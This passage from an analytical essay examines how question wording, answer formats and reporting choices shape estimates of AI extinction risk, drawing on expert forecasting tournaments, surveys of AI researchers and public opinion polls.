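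| Annual cost per person affected | 0.53 | about 40 times as high |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | about 60 times as high |

The cost per person came from dividing numbers the officials already had. If their original valuations had reflected only their preferences, doing the division for them shouldn't have made much difference. Toma and Bell conclude that the difficulty of the calculation was part of the problem. Officials who felt more certain of their answers or had more experience of such decisions were also more sensitive to impact, which fits this explanation.

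The side-by-side result is harder to interpret because officials saw two versions of one programme that differed only in impact. Anyone who gave both the same value might have felt they had missed the point of the exercise, so some of the improvement may come from officials guessing what the researchers wanted. Officials may also have taken the cost figure as a hint about what to pay attention to, though a less obvious one.

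Officials responded particularly weakly to the number of people a programme reached. Their elasticity was 0.24, so reaching ten times as many people raised the valuation by only about 70%. The same tendency could lead them to undervalue a safeguard like the coding assistant's, which makes a small difference per task on a widely used AI system. Toma and Bell's results suggest that a company or regulator should print the total number of failures prevented as well as the rates, so that officials don't have to multiply.

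### Words instead of numbers

Officials often don't receive a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, to evaluate the plan. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

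US intelligence agencies have since adopted scales that assign a range of probabilities to each phrase. On the 2015 scale, an even chance means 45% to 55%. Analysts also use confidence levels, usually low, moderate and high, or verbs such as "we judge", which indicate little more than that a claim is probably true.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much information these coarser systems lose. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded every forecast to the middle of its category. With three equal categories, for instance, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

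They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse the median score became after rounding, with the average change in brackets.

| | 2015 scale, seven categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
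|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.9% (0.7%) | 1.2% (1.9%) | 7.3% (11.8%) | 22.1% (31.4%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.5%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 9.9% (15.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% (6.1%) | 10.2% (40.4%) | 54.7% (236.1%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |

Rounding forecasts to two or three categories clearly loses information, but rounding them to the 2015 scale barely reduces most forecasters' accuracy. Friedman and colleagues stress that even this small loss is consistent and that superforecasters lose the most. Superforecasters' percentage losses are very large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. A 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three categories, raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times worse but still good.

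The calculation also assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Kennedy's misreading shows that they may not. If they don't, words lose more information in practice than the table suggests.

For AI extinction, even the 2015 scale is too coarse. Its lowest category, "remote", covers probabilities of 1% to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues put forecasts of zero there too. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. An analyst who labeled both "remote" would hide an eightfold disagreement. If extinction doesn't happen, the two forecasts' Brier scores will be nearly the same, at about 0.00001 and 0.0009. But the difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is eight times as large under the experts' forecast.

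People who prefer words to numbers usually argue that numbers look too scientific. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend", and Gold later made a similar complaint about extinction estimates. Friedman and colleagues' results answer part of this objection. The forecasts in their data were personal judgments about complicated events, yet grouping the numbers into coarser categories still lost information. However, people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The results support using numbers for a question such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill by March, but they can't show that the difference between 10% and 12% is meaningful in a ten-year forecast of extinction. The forecasters seldom made such fine distinctions, and about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples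 of five percentage points.

The results also don't show whether readers mistake a personal probability for a measurement. Forecasters can reduce that risk by separating probability from confidence, which is how sound their basis for the estimate is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure. Intelligence reports often blur the two. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only that the evidence was weaker. Someone who believes AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but has little evidence, can avoid this ambiguity by giving the 10% figure and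 adding that they have low confidence in it.

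## How much of an AI extinction estimate comes from the way the question was asked?

The size of an extinction estimate can depend on how the question is asked. In one survey, people from the same sample gave median estimates of the chance of human extinction that differed by a factor of 750,000, depending on whether they filled in a percentage or completed the phrase "1 in X" after reading some examples. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for percentages, so it is much less clear how much researchers' answers depend on the format.

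### A tournament and a survey of graduates

The survey accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part between June and October. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasoning and spent months trying to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers tried bonuses for participants who argued persuasively and also predicted others' forecasts accurately. Even so, few participants changed their minds. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters'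 was 1%.

These experts probably don't represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did.

The institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions. In a follow-up, it showed people from this sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the chance of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), of a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and of a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

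| Median estimate for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings swap the two figures in the third column and give 1 in 30 million as the probability of extinction from any cause. AI is only one possible cause, so the smaller probability must be for AI.

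The new method greatly lowered both estimates but hardly changed the ratio between them. The estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the estimate for extinction from any cause under the first method (2% against 5%) and 50% under the second. The graduates may have had a fairly stable sense of how AI ranks among the threats to humanity but very little sense of how large any of those threats is.

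The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate or closer to what people really believe. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year if the risk is constant, and that includes the risk from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which corresponds to a yearly risk roughly a thousand times higher. Natural hazards may threaten humans less because humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million still looks too low.

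Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He acknowledges that the tournament's own figures could be too high or too low.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up switched the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show how much each change mattered. Either could plausibly have caused a large drop in the estimates.

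People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see "1 in X" for lotteries and freak accidents. A tiny probability is also easier to write as "1 in X" than as a decimal with a row of zeros. If "1 in X" makes a given risk seem larger, as the medical experiments suggest, a respondent who is only slightly worried may choose a bigger X to express that.

The examples gave people something to compare extinction with. Anyone who thought extinction was less likely than a random baby growing up to be president had to give a probability below 1 in 10 million, and both medians were just below that. The examples may have helped people think about small probabilities. They may also have caused anchoring, pulling people's estimates towards the numbers in the examples by making an answer in the millions seem expected.

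An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving each person one of six versions of the question:

| | No examples | Mostly common examples | Mostly rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey | Untested | Untested |
| "1 in X" | Untested | Untested | Follow-up |

The examples would use the same format as the answer, so the chance of dying from lightning would appear as "0.0003%" in the top row. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested parts of this design, including a "1 in X" version with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

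Because the answers span so many orders of magnitude, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. The drop in the survey was

log₁₀(1/20) − log₁₀(1/15,000,000) ≈ 5.9,

or nearly six orders of magnitude. Comparing the two cells without examples would show how much of this comes from the format alone. Comparing the two outer cells in the top row would show what rare examples do when people still answer in percentages. If those two effects don't add up to the drop between the original and the follow-up, the examples matter more in one format than in the other. The experiment needn't be large. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, 100 people per group would pin down the difference between two groups to within about 0.8. (An answer of 0% has no logarithm, so the researchers should report medians too.)

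Such an experiment would show what changes people's estimates, but not which version produces the most accurate ones. To test accuracy, the survey would also need to ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from an uncommon accident that wasn't among the examples. A format that works well for accidents might still work badly for extinction, but it would be a better choice than one that works badly for both.

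Ideally, AI researchers and superforecasters would also take part. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect both groups less than the public, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a far smaller effect could matter. If the new method lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

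### What a researcher means by "5%"

The best-known estimates from AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Everyone answered a general question about extremely bad outcomes and one of three more specific questions, assigned at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 to defend the surveys, gives the wordings.

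| What the 2023 survey asked about | Median |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |

The question about control produced the highest median, although losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine.

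The forum writer titotal doubts that researchers who answer "5%" mean 1 in 20. In titotal's view, many of them think extinction from AI is extremely unlikely but possible, and have never tried to work out a probability. When a survey asks for a percentage, they pick one that sounds very low. Since most percentages people see are between 1 and 99, they might write 5%. If the survey had asked for "1 in X", they might have answered 1 in a million based on the same vague belief.

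Grace argues in her FAQ that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that respondents round up, but, as titotal pointed out, it doesn't answer the anchoring argument, which assumes that respondents have no precise figure in mind to round.

Her point about the higher answers is stronger. Many respondents gave answers above 5%. If someone who writes 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear whether someone who writes 10% means less than 2%, or what someone who writes 50% means. It is hard to believe that a person who writes 50% thinks extinction is almost impossible.

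Grace also argues that if percentages led people to exaggerate, those who had thought more about the subject should have given lower estimates. But researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This is weak evidence, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and they probably discuss it in percentages too.

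Researchers who had given AI's impacts little or very little thought also gave a median estimate of 5%. AI Impacts uses this to argue, convincingly, that the result doesn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it also makes the number look less reliable. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", so some of these researchers may simply have chosen a figure that seemed suitable for a small risk.

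The FAQ also describes the finding as robust because all the question variants gave medians of 5% or 10%. Comparing the variants tests whether setting a time limit or naming a cause changes the answers, but it can't test for anchoring, because every variant asked for a percentage. If that format raises answers, it could raise them all by about the same amount, and the medians would still agree.

The tournament offers some evidence against the strongest form of titotal's argument. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, and even the graduates' was 0.001%. So people can give answers far below 1% when asked for a percentage, at least when the date is close. But the graduates' first answer for 2030, equal to 1 in 100,000, was still 300 times their later answer for 2100.

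Grace is right that the effect in the tournament's public survey needs replication before anyone relies on it. As of October 2025, she knew of no other study that had observed it. But wording can change experts' answers a great deal. Yarrow Bouchard notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that AI Impacts got median dates 69 years apart for two similar milestones, AI doing all tasks and AI doing all occupations. The two milestones may not be exactly equivalent, but few people would expect a gap that large.

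Anchoring probably inflates some of the low answers, especially from people with no settled view, and affects answers such as 30% or 50% much less. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Another round of percentages would show whether opinion has shifted, but it wouldn't show whether the question format inflates the estimates.

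### One set of answers, two headlines

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* covers a 2022 AI Impacts survey that asked 738 researchers about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform humans at every task. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. Both figures accurately summarize the answers, but the second sounds considerably more alarming.

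To see how both can be true, imagine 100 researchers. Thirty say 0%, 22 say 5% and 48 say 20%. The middle answers are 5%, so that is the median, while the mean is 10.7%. Now suppose titotal is right about everyone who said 5%, and they all really meant one in a million:

| | As answered | If "5%" meant one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Mean | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 48% |

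The median falls sharply, while the other two figures change little or not at all. So if anchoring affects only the low answers, it casts doubt on the claim that the typical researcher gives 5%, but not on the claim that a large minority sees a substantial risk. Grace's argument about the higher answers supports only the second claim. The mean has a different weakness, because a few answers of 90% can raise it a lot.

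When people answer in round numbers, a few different answers can also move the median a lot. If three of the 22 researchers who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%. The doubling in the question about control may therefore reflect only a small shift in opinion.

A newspaper describing researchers' views would do best to print both the median and the share who answered above 10%, and ideally also the share who answered 0% or 1%. Someone calculating an expected loss needs the mean, because a 20% answer should count for more than a 10% one.

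### What the question counted as a catastrophe

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about AI Impacts' 2023 survey results said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey questions either combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment or gave extinction as one example of an extremely bad outcome. Literal extinction could account for only a small share of the 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how large that share is, and that some respondents described other disasters when they explained their answers.

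Some questions also asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a question about superintelligence begins "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" (HLMI is high-level machine intelligence). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that not every researcher takes this for granted. He declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. A researcher who doubts that such machines will ever exist should give a lower figure without this assumption.

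Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and came to regret doing so, partly because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Specifying a mechanism would make the question clearer, but it might not make the estimates more trustworthy, since the version that gave loss of control as the cause produced the highest median.

A lower threshold for catastrophe can make much higher probabilities reasonable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Cyberattacks could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

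Whether two groups seem to disagree can also depend on the outcome and period they are asked about. After the tournament, Karger's institute brought together 22 people, about half of them worried about AI and the rest sceptical, who spent some 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of disasters, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both the period and the outcome had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but Karger takes the result to mean that the groups disagree largely about timing.

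The question alone can't explain the 250-fold gap, because both groups answered the same one. The same is true of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament. A badly designed format could raise or lower everyone's estimates, but that wouldn't explain why informed people who answer in the same format disagree so much.

### Asking without a probability

Some critics would rather not ask researchers for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they could see into the future, and reveal little about how uncertain or varied their views are. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

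Researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers and alignment and control in 4.0%, so at most 7.4% mentioned either one. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6%.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey "suggests not". She accepts that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. But even 7.4% would not justify her conclusion, because asking people for their one greatest worry doesn't reveal whether they are concerned about anything else. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening or because they work on it.

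The two surveys' results may be consistent. Only about 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Most of the others would probably not mention extinction unprompted, but they could still consider it possible when a survey raised it. The open question better shows what researchers are already thinking about, but it can't measure how likely they think extinction is, which is what AI Impacts wanted to know.

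AI Impacts and O'Donovan also disagree about the open survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. Both figures for the open survey are correct, but they count different groups. Of the 99,516 people emailed, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 remained for analysis after exclusions (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any response, so it should be compared with the 7.6%. AI Impacts still had the higher response rate. It also paid people to respond and did not mention risk in its invitation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored AI Impacts' email and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to answer.

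Surveys can also avoid probabilities by asking about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Nobody can convert that result into an extinction estimate. One researcher might want a slowdown because they see a 30% risk of extinction, another because they see a 1% risk, and a third because they expect job losses. The total also combines people who would accept slower progress with people who want a halt.

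### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts about the future of AI. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. It described the three scenarios only after asking this question.

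The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes. The difference is familiar from elections, where a candidate with a predicted 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning, as Bouchard noted in criticising the report. titotal then worked through what the mistake could do to the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The average vote share they should expect is

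*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% probability (*p*) and expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens (*a*) and 20% if it doesn't (*b*). These figures are much like titotal's, and they imply a predicted vote share of 36%. Someone with the same view of the panel who predicts a 23% vote share must give rapid progress a probability of about 4%. The vote share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the forecaster is sure that the whole panel will get it right.

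The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, which rewards people for giving the average they expect. If it used the absolute error instead, the best answer in this example would be 20%, because progress will probably not be rapid and 20% of the panel would then choose "rapid". Probably few respondents worked this out after reading three pages of scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but some respondents probably misunderstood what they were being asked.

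The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. Karger also argued that asking a stubborn forecaster to predict the panel's answer helps to separate the group's view from the forecaster's own. That separation is far from complete, since Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. titotal's proposal is better. It would ask forecasters directly for the probability of rapid progress, then add a question about the panel that can be scored. Karger replied that the mistake had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the mistake concerned only one of 18 questions and didn't invalidate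 the rest.

Bouchard had also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" progress scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. No option described less progress, which may have led people to treat this one as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. The same author said in November 2025 that LEAP was testing how framing affects its panel's answers and would share the results later. If those tests ask AI experts for the same small probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X", they could show whether the enormous drop among the graduates also occurs among experts.

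## What do members of the public do with AI risk figures?

Pollsters usually ask people how dangerous they think AI is without showing them anyone's estimate, so the results can't show how the public would react if Hubinger's "more than 10%" were written as a ratio or a yearly rate. The polls do show that people's stated beliefs shift with the answer options, and that reporters can turn one set of answers into very different headlines. The closest thing to an experiment with AI risk figures is an informal poll by AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers.

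### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

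The median estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%, so some people must have given very high answers. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Two of the buttons covered probabilities below 5%, and the researchers think seeing them made low answers feel more acceptable. A similar effect was much stronger among the 912 graduates, whose estimates fell sharply when they filled in "1 in X" after reading examples of rare events.

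The overall median may also depend on how AI Impacts converted button answers into numbers. It used roughly the geometric mean of each button's range. For 5–25% that is √(5 × 25) ≈ 11%, the same as the overall median, so the middle answer may have come from someone who pressed that button. Using the midpoint would have turned the same answer into 15%.

Reading an argument made little difference to participants' estimates. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares describe 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. Some of the changes also occurred because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

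Ratings of how convincing an argument is seem a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind. The control among the eleven arguments was simply that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It came third from last at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

Counterarguments mattered more. In the first round, they appeared beneath each argument, and of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The first round was small, and other differences between the rounds could have contributed, but the result fits the idea that the content a writer includes can affect readers' estimates as much as the wording.

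AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. The poll's results are useful mainly for suggesting what a proper experiment could test.

### Did the experts' 5% pull estimates down?

The argument citing expert opinion did worst of the eleven at raising estimates. This surprised the researchers, because people who worry about AI often cite experts. A reader of the post suggested that people overstate their estimates at first and then move towards whatever number they see. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while at least half the participants had started at 11% or more.

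That would be anchoring, but people could also have a more rational reason to change their estimates. Someone who guesses 30% and then learns that specialists say 5% has discovered that better-informed people are less worried, so it is sensible to lower the estimate. If that is what happened, the argument was the least effective at alarming people because they learned from it.

Chance is a third possible explanation. If the researchers divided 500 people evenly among eleven arguments, about 45 read each one. A typical argument would have moved nine of them up and seven down. With groups that small, the lowest-ranked argument could easily have moved more people down than up, even if all eleven worked equally well.

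AI Impacts published the individual responses, so part of the explanation can be checked. If the quoted figure moved people's estimates toward it, those who started below 5% should have gone up and those who started above it should have gone down. High first answers tend to fall anyway when people are asked again, so the fair comparison is with people who started at the same level and read a different argument.

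A new experiment could go further by randomly telling people that experts say 1%, 5% or 20%, or giving them no figure. If people's second estimates moved with the figure they saw, that would show the figure caused the change. To distinguish anchoring from deference to experts, the experiment could show some participants the same number as the result of a lottery draw, which nobody has a reason to defer to. Without such a test, the suggestion is plausible but unproven. If it is right, campaigners who quote 5% to alarm people could lower the estimates of an audience that already believes the risk is higher.

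### One poll, several headlines

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Hubinger's post, Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults conducted by Public First. Respondents chose a phrase to describe the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
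| None | 7% | |
| No answer | 15% | |

The first three shares come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the next two from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* [Poll: Most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real] (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, adds the first four rows to get 78%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives 22% for a very small risk or none, which agrees with Sputnik's figures.

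An editor can accurately write that 17% of Americans consider the danger almost certain, that 63% see at least a moderate risk, or that 78% see some risk. It would be just as accurate to write that more Americans call the risk moderate, small or nonexistent (48%) than call it significant or almost certain (37%).

The 78% is the least informative total, because it combines people who expect the end of humanity with people who only decline to rule it out. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38%, would presumably be counted in it too. Landymore's "terrified" also goes beyond the answers, because respondents described the size of a risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

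Even the 17% is ambiguous. Landymore writes that these people are almost certain AI "could" wipe us out, while Sputnik writes that they think it almost certainly will. These are different beliefs, since a person can be sure that something is possible and still think it improbable.

The phrases don't correspond to specific numbers either, just as "a fair chance" didn't for Kennedy and his general. One respondent might call a 5% risk small because it probably won't happen, and another might call it significant because everyone would die. The question, as reported, also set no date, so the answers aren't comparable with an estimate for the next decade.

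### Destroying humanity, extinction and harm

Other polls described the outcome differently. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026, only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

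The public's fear probably didn't halve in the months between the two polls. "Destroy humanity" can cover the collapse of civilisation, whereas extinction means that nobody survives. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer for someone who has a vague worry and no number in mind. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. Since 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least 13% of respondents must have thought both outcomes likely. They may expect great benefits followed by a disaster, or they may be quick to answer "likely".

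Questions about worry produce high figures even more easily. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", though only 38% were very concerned. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be concerned, and "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will destroy".

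CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. That description covers harms far short of extinction, such as an AI agent emptying someone's bank account. The result is compatible with the other polls, but it isn't evidence that most people expect extinction or even consider it a serious possibility.

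Leaving out a middle option can also make opinion look more lopsided. In a CNN poll by the firm SSRS that month, 88% were concerned about AI one day surpassing human intelligence and 12% were excited, which leaves nobody in between, as reported by 김 (2026) in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려*. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that offered a neutral answer, in which 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, 18% were more excited, and 19% were neutral. Concern outweighs excitement by about seven to one in the first poll and three to one in the second, but the polls also differ in subject and date, so the missing option can't explain the whole difference.

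YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the same measure for 2023 and 2026, which makes the change over time easier to interpret. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. A single national percentage would not show this difference.

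### Ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability and instead uses emphasis framing, indicating how seriously to take the danger by placing it next to two others.

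Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and many of them objected to comparing AI with risks such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. About 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet.

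The researchers suggest that comparing AI with other major threats may provoke a backlash, but they acknowledge that their data don't establish one. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse may still consider AI dangerous and want the government to act. About 31% of the new sample disagreed with the statement, but those who cited other priorities made up only roughly 11% of everyone asked, which limits how much harm the comparison could have done. Some of them were also thinking of climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

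The researchers also asked people who agreed to explain why, but didn't formally analyse their comments. The comparison at the end of the statement may have gained more support than it lost. To find out, researchers would have to give half their participants the statement without the comparison, then ask everyone how likely extinction is and what the government should do about it.

Rethink Priorities has a stake in how the public responds to AI risk figures. It treats the objections partly as a problem for people who communicate AI risk, and suggests that spreading the usual replies to them might increase public support for AI safety. This stake doesn't make its count of the objections unreliable.

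Agreement with the same statement also varied widely between surveys, even though the wording stayed fixed. A YouGov poll of American voters in July 2023 found 70% agreement, 11 points more than Rethink Priorities had found, and in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. If two polls with different wordings differ by ten points, the wording may therefore not be the cause.

### An evening at Harvard

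The YouGov and undergraduate figures appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study of a more committed audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The event lasted about an hour, including questions from the audience.

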